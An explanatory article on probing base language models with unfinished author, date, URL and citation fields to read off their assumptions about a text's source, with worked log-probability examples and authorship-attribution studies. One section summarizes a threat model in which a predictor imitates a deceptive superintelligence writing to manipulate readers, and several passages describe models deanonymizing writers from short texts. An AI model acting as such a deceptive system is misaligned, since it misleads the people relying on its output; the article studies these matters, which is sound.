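# Reading a base model's assumptions about a document from the author, date and source fields it fills in

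## Why a text predictor has to guess where a text came from

A base model is a language model trained only to predict the next token in existing text. When it continues a document, its predictions depend on what kind of document the opening appears to come from. They reflect some assumption about this even when the prompt contains no name, date or web address. One way to learn about that assumption is to use a metadata probe, a prompt that ends with an unfinished metadata field (a labelled slot such as "Author:" or "Date:") for the model to fill in. Interpreting the results requires understanding why learning to predict text would give a model any information about authors and dates.

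A token is a unit of text: a word, a piece of a word or a single character. *Context Collapse* (2026) gives the example of "understand", which can be split into three tokens, the common fragments "un", "der" and "stand". A large model's vocabulary typically has 30,000 to 100,000 tokens, according to *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (2026), and the model gives every one of them a probability at each position in a text. In that paper's example, "nice" and "bad" are likely after "Yesterday, the weather was", and "cat" is unlikely. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it. Training adjusts the model to give higher probabilities to the tokens that actually come next. The penalty for each token is the negative natural logarithm of its probability, measured in nats. The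 penalty is 0.11 nats for a token with a probability of 0.9 and 4.61 nats for one with a probability of 0.01.

Chat assistants start as base models. Developers format the user's request as one turn of a dialogue and have the model write the next turn, which belongs to a character called the Assistant. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes how a further phase, post-training, then adjusts the model towards helpful and accurate Assistant turns and away from harmful ones. Even without post-training, a base model can serve as a rudimentary assistant if its input is formatted as a dialogue. A University of New Mexico tutorial compares the base and chat versions of one small model, Ministral-3-8B, on the message "I'm feeling overwhelmed with work. What should I do?" The base version continues the user's text because nothing marks the message as one turn of a conversation.

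The line between base models and instruction-trained models is no longer clear in practice. Arcee AI wrote in *Trinity Large*, its announcement of a 2026 model family, that most models released as "base" have some instruction data mixed in. For researchers who want a pure predictor, the company also published TrueBase, a checkpoint taken 10 trillion tokens into training, with no instruction data. The dataset for the full run of 17 trillion tokens included more than 8 trillion tokens of synthetic text, so much of what a current base model learns to continue had no human author in the ordinary sense.

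### What prediction rewards

The unfinished sentence "The president spoke again last night about the war in" would probably continue with "Vietnam" if a newspaper columnist wrote it in 1968, and with "Iraq" if a blogger wrote it in 2003. Both words are grammatical, so a predictor will do better on the next word if it can tell from the rest of the page which of the two is writing.

Bayes' rule describes how much better. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic small, that these two are the only candidates, and that the training data hold nine such blog posts for every such column. That ratio is the prior: how probable each source is before anyone has read the text. The likelihood is how probable the text is if it came from a given source; say the sentence is three times as probable from the columnist. The posterior, how probable each source is once the text has been read, combines them:

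P(source | text) = P(source) × P(text | source) / P(text)

The divisor is the same for every source and only makes the posteriors add up to one. Here the odds are nine to three in favor of the blog, so the posteriors are 75% for the blog and 25% for the column. The best forecast of the next word is an average of the two writers' probabilities, weighted by those posteriors. If the columnist writes "Vietnam" here nine times in ten and the blogger one time in a hundred, the average is 23%. If the source were known to be the column, the predictor could give "Vietnam" 90%, and its loss on that word would be 1.35 nats lower. If the text also has "on all three networks" after "last night", and that phrase is twenty times as probable from the columnist, the posterior for the column rises to 87% and the forecast for "Vietnam" rises from 23% to 78%. The added phrase has nothing to do with Vietnam,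 but it changes the forecast because it is evidence of when the text was written.

Many tokens can be predicted without guessing where the text came from. *Generalization Bounds* therefore splits the model's score for the next word into a part for short-range language habits, which hold in any document, and a part for a hidden context that belongs to the document as a whole. Where the hidden context matters, it can include a lot. Marks and colleagues argue that a predictor needs a model of Barack Obama to continue one of his speeches, and needs to model the beliefs and plans of the characters and the implied author to continue a story. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) go further in *Conditioning Predictive Models*. They argue that a strong predictor also needs some model of the world around the author, because what people write depends on their surroundings. They describe the time of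 writing as "a hidden variable that the model has to estimate".

Training comes close to producing this behaviour on artificial text, where the right answer can be computed. In *Learning Source Structure*, Feder and Urbanke (2026) trained small transformers (the type of neural network behind current language models) on sequences from sources whose settings changed every time. For such data, the predictor with the lowest expected loss is the Bayesian one, which weighs all possible sources by their posteriors. In the simplest experiment, the sequences were coin tosses. One network was trained only on coins that land heads 20% or 80% of the time, and the other on coins of every bias. On new tosses of 20% and 80% coins, the first network's better prior made its total loss over 256 predictions 2.293 bits lower than the second's (a bit is 0.69 nats). Exact Bayesian calculation gives a difference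 of 2.290 bits.

In another experiment, closer to the case of documents, the networks trained on an equal mixture of three families of sources, with no label showing which family a sequence came from. After four tokens, the predictions of two four-layer networks were only 0.0052 and 0.0025 bits per token worse than those of the exact Bayesian mixture. Structure that was hard to see took more layers and more training to learn. Web text is far messier, and nobody can write down its true list of sources and their priors, so a large model's predictions can't be compared with an exact answer.

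Saying that a model "infers" an author therefore means that its predictions shift, as the text goes on, roughly as they would if something were weighing candidate authors. It does not mean that the model performs a Bayesian calculation internally. Hubinger and colleagues picture a predictor as a network of hidden states of the world, and a prompt as setting off "a sort of back inference" to the states that would have produced it. But they introduce both pictures with the word "conceptually", and they list a loose collection of heuristics among the things a real model might be.

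*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) gives evidence for this caution. When the order of the data carries no information, any Bayesian learner's forecasts should, roughly, not drift on average as it reads more samples that it generated itself. Falck and colleagues tested large models for this property, found violations, and concluded that the models' learning from examples in the prompt was not Bayesian.

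Predictions can also agree when the underlying posteriors differ. Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026) make this point in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* to criticize studies that compare predictions alone. Someone certain that a coin is fair and someone who thinks it has either two heads or two tails, with even odds, both give heads a 50% chance on the next toss. To recover the posterior, Aswadi and colleagues sample many long continuations of a prompt, compute the coin's bias from each one, and treat the distribution of the results as the model's posterior. On a network trained on coins of every bias, the result was close to the exact posterior. A metadata probe also reads a hidden variable off a continuation, but its prompt names the variable.

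### Where documents state their origin

Documents on the web often include their author, date or source. A newspaper article has a byline and a date at the top. Emails start with header lines for the sender and the time, and many end with a signature. Forums show a username beside each comment, company pages have a footer with a name and a copyright year, and the reference list of a scientific paper gives authors, years and journals. URLs are common in links and citations.

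The position of such a field affects what a model can learn from it, because the model predicts text from left to right. A byline above an article helps the model predict the text below it, so training on the article teaches the model what that writer's articles look like. When a signature comes at the end of a letter, the model has to predict the name from the letter itself, and training directly rewards it for naming the author.

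Much of the information about a text's author, date and source never reaches the training data. C4, an influential web corpus, kept only lines that ended in a terminal punctuation mark. Freeburg (2026), in *The Announcement Carries the Cue*, points out that this removed headings, since they do not end in full stops. The same rule removes most bylines and datelines that stand on their own line. The extraction tool used for another corpus, DCLM, keeps about 10% more text than a common alternative, including section titles. The cleaning pipeline in *ReScraper* (2026) first drops page headers, footers, menus and comment forms as whole lines. It does not edit within lines at that stage, so an author's name is removed from the page header but kept in the opening sentence. Some developers add the information back, as in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), where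 each training document comes with an address such as en.wikipedia.org.

A base model therefore learns to predict documents as they are after the pipeline has processed them. Hubinger and colleagues compare the whole process of collecting, filtering and tokenizing text to a camera. In this comparison, the model predicts what the camera would show, so it can't predict a fact that could never appear in the picture.

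Even so, models infer enough about a text's source to surprise people. Users of base models call it "truesight" when a model picks up from a prompt who wrote it, or in what circumstances. In an early case, the GPT-4 base model named the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen as the author of new comments. Gwern's bibliography of the subject, the *‘truesight (stylometry)’ directory* (2023), now includes 2026 reports about chat assistants. In one of them, a journalist found that 150 words were enough to identify her.

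### Why it matters which document the model assumes

The question became pressing for AI safety with *Conditioning Predictive Models*, which proposes getting useful work out of a powerful predictor while it remains only a predictor. The user supplies an observation, such as the first lines of a research report, and reads what would most probably follow. This is called conditioning, and the hope is that it can produce the work of very capable human researchers without anyone having to build an AI agent with its own goals. But a prompt is only an observation, so including the words "New York Times" doesn't make the text an article that really appeared at nytimes.com.

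A small change to a document's apparent source can greatly change how a model continues it. When Hubinger and colleagues gave a version of GPT-3.5 the heading "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", the model began by writing that, regrettably, no single solution exists, which is what most real articles with such a title would say. When they put "ARC Technical Report:" before the heading (ARC is the Alignment Research Center, a research group), the model wrote that there was a full solution and began to outline it. We can't tell from the output alone whether this was the best attempt the model could produce or only a prediction of a report that claims success.

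A prompt can fail because it reads like fiction. The title "The Definitive Alignment Textbook (with endorsements)" would suit a serious book or an April Fools' post equally well. Future dates carry a similar risk. When asked to judge whether newspaper excerpts were authentic, another GPT-3.5 model often rejected those dated after 2022, including some that it had accepted with earlier dates. It did so erratically, and might reject an article dated 2050 but accept the same article dated 2100. It also accepted an article about snow in New York dated July, so it was hardly checking whether dates fit the events described.

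A prompt can also fail if it describes something that almost certainly never happened. The better explanation may then be that somebody wrote the text as a prompt, since training data contain prompts, and in that case the most probable continuation is more of the prompt. Hubinger and colleagues count this among the minor problems, because a model that only extends its prompts is of little use and developers will want to fix it anyway.

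They worry much more about text that the model treats as the work of another AI. An exceptionally strong game of chess suggested exceptional human players in 1990, but a computer by 2022. Similarly, the better the research a predictor is asked for, the more likely it is that an AI wrote it, and that AI may not be safe. In the extreme case, the model predicts what a deceptive superintelligence would publish to manipulate its readers. That case is speculative, and it assumes the predictor can imitate such a system well enough to do harm. The milder claim, that good prose on certain subjects now suggests a machine author, doesn't need that assumption, and it has become more plausible as training data has come to include more synthetic text.

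Their evidence for it was, in effect, a metadata probe. A GPT-3.5 model had written a bland article under the heading "The future of AI". When the words "This article was written by" came after the article, the model completed them with "an AI writer". When the same words came directly under the heading, before any article, it completed them with "Sophia". The finished article may have read like machine output. Or articles that end with such a line may mostly be AI-written, in which case the added words were themselves part of the reason for the answer. The model's instruction training may also have inclined it to call itself an AI.

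## How to append a field and read the answer

A single completion, as in the GPT-3.5 test, shows one answer but not how likely it was. The model may have given "An AI writer" a probability of 90%, or of 10% with many human names almost as likely. A careful experimenter therefore reads the probabilities and compares them with those the model gives for the same field after a different text.

### Choosing the text and the field

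The text should not contain the answer. A signature, a username in a quoted reply or a link to the writer's own site lets the model copy the name. *Truesight*, a proposal for a benchmark of author inference on the forum LessWrong, lists some subtler giveaways: named companies and places, distinctive formatting, and writing that the model has memorized from its training data. It proposes running each text in several versions, for instance with names masked, punctuation normalized or sentences paraphrased. If the answer disappears when an employer's name is masked, the model was probably relying on the employer rather than the style.

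There is no standard length for the excerpt. In The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, journalist Kelsey Piper describes how an assistant recognized her from 150 words. Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026) reports that the assistant was Claude Opus 4.7 and the snippets were unpublished. Claude also recognized a Semafor writer from a passage in his 2019 book, but this is weaker evidence because it may have memorized the book. It could not identify people who had published nothing under their real names. Another blogger gave recent assistants four college application drafts from 2003, the longest of them 602 words, and none of the assistants named the writer correctly. These tests put a question to chat assistants, but a base model can also only recognize a writer whose work, or something like it, was in its training data.

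The field goes after the text so that the model can use the text when filling it in. Its wording and layout should match those of a real document of the same kind. A forum comment might end with "- comment by", a newspaper article with "Written by", and a saved web page with "Source:". The wording and layout can themselves change the answer, so they have to be identical for every text in a comparison, including the line breaks.

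Even a space at the end of the prompt affects the answer. Most vocabularies store a word together with the space before it, so " Beth" is one token, and the model can produce that token after "- comment by". If the prompt already ends with a space, the model has to continue with "Beth" alone, and a lone space token followed by a name is rare in training data. *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters* (2024) gives an example in which GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, completes a proverb correctly but gets it wrong when one space is added to the prompt. *Are you going to finish that?* (2026) explains that the end of a prompt forces a token boundary, which biases the prediction if the text would normally have no boundary there. In English, ending the template on a whole word or a colon avoids this problem because the model can then generate the space as part of the next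 token.

### From tokens to names

Models output log probabilities, where −0.17 means a probability of about 85% and −2.84 means about 6%. Anyone who has the model's weights can get the log probability of every token in the vocabulary from a single run, but a commercial interface may list only the top few. If the interface also reports log probabilities for prompt tokens, the researcher can score an unlisted name by adding it to the end of the prompt and reading its log probability there.

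Many names take more than one token. The tokens' probabilities then multiply, as they do over a whole text, by the chain rule that Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023) set out in *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?*:

P(name | prompt) = P(token 1 | prompt) × P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × …

Suppose a model assigns a probability of 6% to " Maria", then 50% to " Lind", then 90% to "qvist". The full name has a probability of 0.06 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 2.7%, and the rest of the 6% goes to other names that start with "Maria". With log probabilities, the calculation is a sum. Some names are also the start of longer ones, as "Sam" is of "Samantha". Where that matters, the calculation should include the probability of the line break after the name.

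One person's name can be spelled several ways. "Maria Lindqvist", "M. Lindqvist" and "mlindqvist" split the probability of a single author, so another author with only one spelling can rank first even when Lindqvist is more probable. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) describes this problem using the example of "computer" and "PC". Since the field can hold only one spelling at a time, the probabilities of the spellings can be added together, after converting them from log probabilities. The paper instead reweights each answer by how probable it is without the question, which also helps against names that are common everywhere.

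A list of accepted spellings can't cover every way a model might write an author's name. Someone pasted a post by the blogger Dynomight into the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and added "Author:". The model wrote "dynomiiiiiiiiiight", and repeated samples also added i's. The blogger suspected an old subscription form that spelled the name that way. A researcher who counted only "dynomight" would have marked this answer wrong.

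The same spelling can also break into tokens in more than one way. In a toy vocabulary that Chirkova and colleagues use, "cab" can be one token, "ca" and "b", "c" and "ab", or three single letters. Strictly, the probability of the word is the sum over all four. The usual shortcut is to score only the standard split, and they estimated the resulting error for GPT-2 and the multilingual model BLOOM. In most cases the log-likelihood changed by less than 0.5%, and the worst case was about 2%. At a log probability of −10, a 2% change is 0.2 nats, or a factor of 1.2 in probability. The error may be larger for rare names. GPT-2 put almost all the probability on the standard split for 90% of the words in Wikipedia text, but less than half for 0.7% of the words, such as "Pugong" and "temnospondyls". Many usernames are probably more like those words than like ordinary English.

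### Two comments, two models

The most useful worked example comes from janus, a pseudonymous researcher who studies base models, in a comment on the essay *The case for more ambitious language model evals*. The essay argued that tests of chat assistants miss abilities like truesight, and gave anecdotes about the GPT-4 base model recognizing its users. Janus quantified the claim using two other comments there, one by Gwern and one by Beth Barnes, who founded METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The essay discusses GPT-4-base, so neither comment can have been in that model's training data.

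The prompt was the text of one comment and, on a new line, "- comment by". It didn't name the site or the thread. After Gwern's comment, GPT-4-base gave " gw" a probability of 0.8458 and " G" 0.0745. These almost always continued as "gwern" and "Gwern", so janus added the two probabilities to get about 92%. No other token reached 1%.

Barnes's comment gave a much less clear result. The top token was " adam" with 7.9%, then " ev" with 7.6%, " Daniel" with 6.3% and " Beth" with 5.9%. " Adam" followed with 3.1%, which brings the total for Adam to 11% if both spellings meant the same person. Gwern quotes 0.96% for "Ajeya" and 0.27% for "Paul" from the same distribution, the first names of two other well-known writers on AI safety. The model failed to identify Barnes by the usual standard.

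But janus also measured " Beth" after Gwern's comment, where it had a probability of only 0.005%. The log probability was −2.8385 after Barnes's own comment and −9.8393 after Gwern's. Janus called the difference the information gain:

gain = log P(name | text, template) − log P(name | control text, template)

For Barnes, the difference in log probability is 7.0008 nats, so her name was e^7.0008, or about 1,098, times as probable after her own comment as after somebody else's. Janus then ran the same prompts on davinci-002, a weaker base model with the same training cutoff.

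| Model | Token | After Gwern's comment | After Barnes's comment | Gain for the true author |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-base | " gw" | −0.17 (84.6%) | −3.74 (2.4%) | 3.57 nats (×35) |
| GPT-4-base | " Beth" | −9.84 (0.005%) | −2.84 (5.9%) | 7.00 nats (×1,098) |
| davinci-002 | " gw" | −4.36 (1.3%) | −5.79 (0.3%) | 1.43 nats (×4.2) |
| davinci-002 | " Beth" | −10.58 (0.003%) | −9.19 (0.01%) | 1.38 nats (×4.0) |

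The top answer depends on the prior as well as on the text, so the ratio can be informative even when the top answer is wrong. Someone who seldom comments has a low prior, and the model may rank regular commenters higher even when the text fits that person best. The prior is the same after both texts, so dividing one probability by the other cancels it and leaves how much better the first text fits the name than the second does. "Adam" may have led the list after Barnes's comment only because people called Adam comment a lot. Janus published no figure for " adam" after Gwern's comment, so we can't check.

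The choice of control text also affects the ratio. Gwern's comment is an awkward control because Gwern got 92% of the probability after it, which left 8% for everybody else and lowered every other name whether or not it fitted the text. Of the probability not assigned to Gwern, Barnes had about 6.0% after her own comment and 0.067% after his, a ratio of about 90, or 4.5 nats. The other 2.5 nats came from Gwern's large share. The effect is still large, but a neutral control text would have given a ratio much smaller than 1,098.

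Adding the two gains for a model avoids this problem, because anything that lowers the probability of both names by the same factor cancels out. For GPT-4-base the sum is 10.57 nats, which means the odds of Gwern against Barnes were about 39,000 times as high after Gwern's comment as after Barnes's. For davinci-002 the sum is 2.82 nats, a factor of 17.

The top answers from davinci-002 would have suggested no ability. Its first choices were " j", " Ra" and " Stuart" after Gwern's comment, and " j", " @" and " El" after Barnes's, none with more than about 4%. Yet both gains had the right sign. Janus expected the same pattern in many other cases where a weak model seems to know nothing. Janus may well be right, but two signs would both be right by chance one time in four. The improvement from davinci-002 to GPT-4-base is easier to see, with the probability of the correct name rising 66-fold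 for Gwern and 576-fold for Barnes.

Repeating the comparison is now difficult. Only people to whom OpenAI had given access could use GPT-4-base. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page listed September 28, 2026 as the shutdown date for davinci-002, and by November the model was no longer on the list of upcoming shutdowns. A new test would need a base model with public weights, such as Llama 3.1 405B, and comments written after its training cutoff.

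Gwern replicated the result for his own writing with a different template. He pasted one of his new comments into GPT-4-base and added "Date: 2024-06-01 / Author: ", and the model easily filled in "Gwern Branwen" or "gwern". He didn't report probabilities or the number of attempts. The prompt as printed ends with a space, so the model can still name the author despite a badly placed token boundary if the signal is strong enough. The prompt also includes a date, which narrows the range of documents the model has to consider. The full name appeared with this template, while "- comment by" mostly produced the username, so counting only one spelling would have missed part of the answer with either template.

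Replies to janus's comment pointed out that this case was easy. Gwern had written more than 11,000 comments on LessWrong, so the model had seen a great deal of his prose. The topic also helped, because few people write publicly and in detail about language models and AI alignment, which left the model only a handful to tell apart by style. GPT-4-base gave substantial probability only to LessWrong commenters, although the prompt never mentioned the site. This did not surprise janus, given how much of the content pointed there.

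Barnes's comment is the more interesting case for that reason, and using another comment on the same essay as the control removes some, but not all, of the effect of topic. Two people answering the same essay can take up different points, and Barnes may have chosen points that someone who runs an evaluation group would choose. *Truesight* describes most evidence of this kind as anecdotal, enough to show that a model can do something but not how reliably. Janus's test has better numbers than most, but it covers only two comments, and a claim about accuracy would need tests on many authors.

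### Drawing samples instead

If an interface doesn't give log probabilities, a researcher can run the same prompt many times and count how often each answer appears. The counts reflect the model's probabilities only at a temperature of 1 (a lower temperature makes likely tokens even likelier) and with no filter that removes unlikely tokens. At a temperature of zero, the completion of janus's prompt with Barnes's comment would begin with " adam" every time, so the counts wouldn't show that " Beth" was nearly as likely.

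If a name has probability p, the chance of seeing it at least once in n samples is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A name with a probability of 6% appears in a set of twelve samples about 52% of the time, which fits janus's guess that someone in Barnes's position might see their name after a dozen or so attempts. It takes 49 samples to raise the chance to 95%. Twelve samples without the name prove little, because a name with a probability of 22% would still be missing from all twelve one time in twenty.

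The standard error of an estimated share is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

With p = 6% and n = 12, the standard error is 6.9 percentage points, which is more than the share itself. A hundred samples reduce it to 2.4 points, and reducing it to one point takes about 560. Control texts need far more samples. After Gwern's comment, " Beth" would turn up about once in 19,000 samples, so estimating that probability to within 10% would take nearly two million. Sampling could have shown that Barnes was one of the candidates for her own comment, but it could hardly have produced the ratio of 1,098.

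Small counts can also look more certain than they are. One reader ran Gwern's comment ten times through each of two models, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct and the public chat version of GPT-4. gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct named Gwern nine times and Wei Dai, another LessWrong writer, once. GPT-4 named Gwern all ten times. The formula gives an error of 9.5 points for nine out of ten and zero for ten out of ten. Zero can't be right, since a model that names Gwern 74% of the time would do so ten times in a row in about one set of ten runs in twenty.

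An advantage of sampling is that it turns up answers nobody thought to score, such as "Dynomiiiiiiiiiight". A sensible procedure is to draw a few dozen samples to find the candidates and their spellings, then score each candidate by its log probability after the text and after the controls. Log probabilities have no sampling error, but they are exact only for one text and one template. Another comment by the same person could give quite different figures, and finding out how different requires testing more comments.

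Asking a chat assistant to name the author is a poor substitute. In examples that Gwern collected, ChatGPT-4 attributed Barnes's comment to famous people in the field, such as Timnit Gebru and Sam Altman, and also attributed Gwern's comment to Gebru. Gwern sees this as mode collapse, the tendency of models to fall back on a few stock answers after post-training. An assistant may also refuse to speculate about a person. *Truesight* therefore recommends scoring a fixed list of options by log probability, which works even if the model would refuse to answer.

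### Date, URL and citation fields

A date field can refer to when a text was written or to the period it is about. The survey *It's High Time* (2025) treats estimating the writing date, known as document dating, as a separate task from estimating the period. After an encyclopedia entry on a battle, the model may well fill in "Date:" with the date of the battle. "Posted on" or "First published" is less ambiguous.

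What the first token shows depends on the date format. If the model writes "June 1, 2024", the first token gives only the month. If it writes "2024-06-01", the first token may give only the decade. The tokenizer of OLMo 2, a family of open models, splits "2002" into "200" and "2", so the probability of a year is the product of two token probabilities. Ending the template with "20" to force a year would split the token "200" and recreate the boundary problem.

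Single answers are especially unreliable for dates. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) gave two OLMo 2 base models ten differently worded prompts that called for the current year. The average answer was between 2011 and 2016, depending on the model and its stage of training, although the training data ran to 2023. At the end of base training, the smaller model's answers had a standard deviation of 15 years across the ten wordings. A model's top-ranked year typically had a probability of only 4% to 6%. Because the distribution is so flat, it makes more sense to add up the probabilities over a decade and average over several templates than to report the top year.

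Verb tense worked much better. They gave models prompts such as "In 2019 there" and found the first year at which "is", "are" and "will" together became more probable than "was" and "were". Over 13 base models, that year was on average within about 10 months of the end of the training data. Appending such a sentence to a document may still be a poor way to date the text. When they told an instruction-trained OLMo 2 model that it was some other year, the year implied by its verbs matched the new one only 1.7% of the time. The tenses seem to reflect when the training data end and to respond little to a date given in the prompt.

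Date fields need control texts as much as author fields do, and here the controls should be real texts of known date. *Chronologic* (2026), a benchmark of how well language models write in the style of the past, uses a separate date predictor trained on 4,325 human-written texts from 1700 to 2020. Suppose the predictor gives a date of 1907 for a passage that is meant to be from 1880. That is an ordinary result if its dates for genuine passages from 1880 average 1905. *Chronologic* therefore compares each error with the errors on real passages of similar date and length, and reports where it falls among them. The same procedure would work for a base model's answers to "First published:".

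A URL field shows the publication first, in the domain. The rest of the address may give a section of the site, a year and a few words of the title. Many addresses start with "https://", so the template can include it and the model doesn't have to generate it. Addresses with and without "www." count as the same site. An address can also identify a person more reliably than a name does. The Llama model that added i's to Dynomight's name wrote the blog's address, dynomight.net, correctly.

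*The case for more ambitious language model evals* describes a Haskell programmer who gave the GPT-4 base model two draft paragraphs of a blog post. After about two rounds of continuation, the model produced a link to the repository for her drafts, with her name in it, although she hadn't asked for a URL. The path in a generated URL deserves less trust than the domain, because a model can easily make up a plausible path to a page that doesn't exist.

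A citation field reveals the most at once, because the model fills in authors, year, title and journal, in a style that also points to a discipline. But each part depends on the parts before it. Once the model has written a surname, it predicts the year for a paper by that person, then the journal for a paper by that person from that year. If the surname is wrong, the year may fit a different paper. Taking the most probable token at each step therefore shows only one citation, built on the first guess. To find out what the model predicts for the year alone, a researcher can sample many whole citations and count the years across all of them, whoever the author is, or use a separate field for the year.

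## Putting the source first and scoring the text

A metadata field can also go above the text, where an article usually has its byline. The researcher then supplies the name, and the model's probabilities for the text below show how well the name fits. This is source-first scoring, and it needs a list of candidate sources, which can be authors, years or web domains. For each candidate, the researcher puts a header such as "By Maria Lindqvist" or "Published 1987" above the text, runs the model over the whole prompt, and adds up the log probabilities of the text's tokens. The header's own tokens stay out of the sum. The total is log p(x | c), where x is the text and c the candidate, and Bayes' rule turns it into a posterior:

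p(c | x) ∝ p(x | c) p(c)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". As before, the posteriors must add up to one.

Suppose a text scores −412.0 nats under source A and −409.5 under source B. Only the difference matters. It is 2.5 nats, and e^2.5 is about 12, so the text is about 12 times as likely under B as under A. With equal priors, B has a posterior of 92%. If A is twenty times as common as B, the odds are 20 to 12 in favor of A, giving A a posterior of about 62%.

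The researcher chooses the prior here, whereas a trailing field mixes in the model's own prior. The chosen prior can be equal for all candidates or based on the number of texts each one has published. Including the header's tokens in the sum brings the model's prior back.

Scoring the text also tends to give steadier results than scoring a label. Min, Lewis and colleagues (2021), in *Noisy Channel Language Model Prompting for Few-Shot Text Classification*, used versions of GPT-2 to compare the two on eleven tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive. They put a label like "It was great" either before the review and scored the review, or after it and scored the label. When the prompt included labelled examples, the best label-first method beat the best label-last method by 3.1 percentage points on average, and its worst result across different label wordings and examples was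 7.2 points higher. The label-last method already had a correction for labels that are probable without any text. Without examples the results were mixed, and label-last scoring with the correction was better on one set of film reviews (80.3% against 77.1%).

### The CTRL experiment

Source attribution with a single large model goes back to *CTRL* (Keskar, McCann and colleagues at Salesforce Research, 2019), which trained a model with 1.63 billion parameters on 140 GB of text. Every training sequence began with a control code, a label for the domain it came from, such as Wikipedia, Project Gutenberg books, Amazon reviews, a collection of web pages called OpenWebText, or one of dozens of subreddits (topic forums on Reddit). The model therefore learned p(x | c) directly. Each sequence had one domain code, so the codes divided the training data into non-overlapping parts, and the formula above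 could rank those parts as sources for any new text. Keskar and colleagues gave all codes the same prior, because priors based on the training data gave the largest domains too much weight.

They published the three top-ranked sources for nine short texts. Names in lower case are subreddits.

| Text | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| "My landlord is suing me for unpaid rent." | legaladvice | personalfinance | frugal |
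| Opening of Shakespeare's first sonnet | Project Gutenberg | Wikipedia | OpenWebText |
| "Carbs are your enemy when you want to get lean." | fitness | loseit | keto |
| Someone wants to be "a fun aunt" and has no interest in babies | babybumps | childfree | twoxchromosome |
| "I don't think women should be allowed to vote." | christianity | atheism | unpopularopinion |
| "Global warming is a real phenomenon." | OpenWebText | changemyview | science |
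| The same without the full stop | eli5 | science | changemyview |
| "Global warming is a lie." | unpopularopinion | conspiracy | science |
| The same without the full stop | eli5 | science | unpopularopinion |

Most of these rankings are plausible, but only the sonnet has a known origin, so the table can't show how accurate the method is. It also gives no probabilities, and the top-ranked candidate may have scored only slightly higher than the second.

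Adding a full stop to "Global warming is a lie" moved unpopularopinion from third place to first, and conspiracy entered the top three while eli5 ("explain like I'm five", a forum for simple explanations) dropped out of it from first place. The full stop adds one term to each sum, the log probability of a full stop there given the code. That term is close to zero for a forum where the words usually end a sentence, but it could be several nats below zero for a forum where they usually come in the middle of a question, as may be true of eli5. The text is only about six tokens long, so one such term can easily determine the ranking.

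Keskar and colleagues warn that attribution does not measure truth. The science forum is in the top three for all four versions of the global warming sentence, including the two that call global warming a lie. Competing claims often appear in the same places because people argue about them there, and the model learns only which language goes with which domain. Similarly, a text that scores well under a scientific journal's address resembles what the journal prints but may still be false.

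### Recognizing writers by likelihood

Researchers had already identified authors by training a separate language model for each one and comparing the likelihoods the models gave a text. *Authorship Attribution Using a Neural Network Language Model* (2016) did this for 16 authors. The approach still works well if there is enough text to train on. In *Attributing authorship via the perplexity of authorial language models*, Huang, Murakami and Grieve (2025) trained a copy of GPT-2 further on each candidate's writing and chose the author whose copy gave the unknown text the lowest perplexity. They were right for 83.6% of texts by 50 bloggers and 99.5% of reviews by 62 film reviewers, with roughly 800 training reviews for each reviewer. In *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models*, Stropkay, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch on eight novelists and matched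 every held-out book to its author. They also attributed the disputed fifteenth Oz book to Ruth Plumly Thompson rather than L. Frank Baum, which agrees with the accepted view.

A general model can attribute a text without extra training if it is given a sample of each candidate's writing. Hu, Zheng and Huang (2024), in *A Bayesian Approach to Harnessing the Power of LLMs in Authorship Attribution*, tested this on film reviews and blog posts. In each of 100 trials, they drew ten authors at random, took one text by each as a sample, and took another text by one of the ten as the unknown. For each author, they gave the model that author's sample, the line "Here is the text from the same author:", and the unknown text, then added up the log probabilities of the unknown text's tokens. They gave all ten authors equal priors, so they attributed the text to the author with the highest sum.

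The base model Llama-3-70B chose the right author for 85% of the reviews and 82% of the blog posts, with a standard error of just under four points. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time. With 50 candidates, accuracy on the reviews was 76%, and the true author was among the top five 87% of the time.

Base models did better than their chat versions. The smaller Llama-3-8B scored 82% on the reviews, and its chat version scored 69%. Asking a model to name the author worked far worse than using it to score the texts. When Hu and colleagues scored the texts with the chat version of Llama-3-70B, it was right 79% of the time, compared with 31% when they asked it for the author. Accuracy fell to 70% without the linking line. Three longer versions of the line, with instructions to attend to style or grammar, gave 83% to 87%, which is within the margin of error.

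One of their examples shows how small the differences are. The unknown text was a review of about 320 words of a documentary about the lawyer Jacques Vergès. It scored −958.41 nats after one author's sample and −964.51 after another's. The difference of 6.10 nats gives odds of about 446 to 1 but is only 0.02 nats per word.

These accuracies don't directly apply to headers that contain only a name. A sample shows the model how someone writes, even if the model has never encountered that person, whereas a name helps only if training connected it with a way of writing. The header "By Maria Lindqvist" may therefore not help the model with an obscure writer whom a one-page sample would identify.

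A sample can also help through its subject matter, since a reviewer who likes horror films will probably review another one. *One-shot Style Transfer LLM log-probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification* (Miralles-González, Huertas-Tato and colleagues, 2025) tried to reduce this effect by having a chat model rewrite each text in a neutral style. A language model then predicted the original from the rewrite, given one example of a neutral rewrite paired with a candidate author's original, and the paper measured how well it did. The rewrite already supplies the content, so the example should mainly help with style. On one fiction dataset, accuracy rose from 70% with a one-billion-parameter model to 89% with an eight-billion-parameter model. On corporate emails, it stayed between 21% and 24% at every model size, perhaps because that dataset is noisy.

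### Costs and sources of error

With a trailing field, one run over the text gives the probability of every possible first token of the answer. Source-first scoring needs a separate run over the whole text for each candidate, because the header affects the calculation for every later token. Sampling answers from a trailing field first can shorten the list of candidates. Source-first scoring also needs an interface that reports log probabilities for the prompt.

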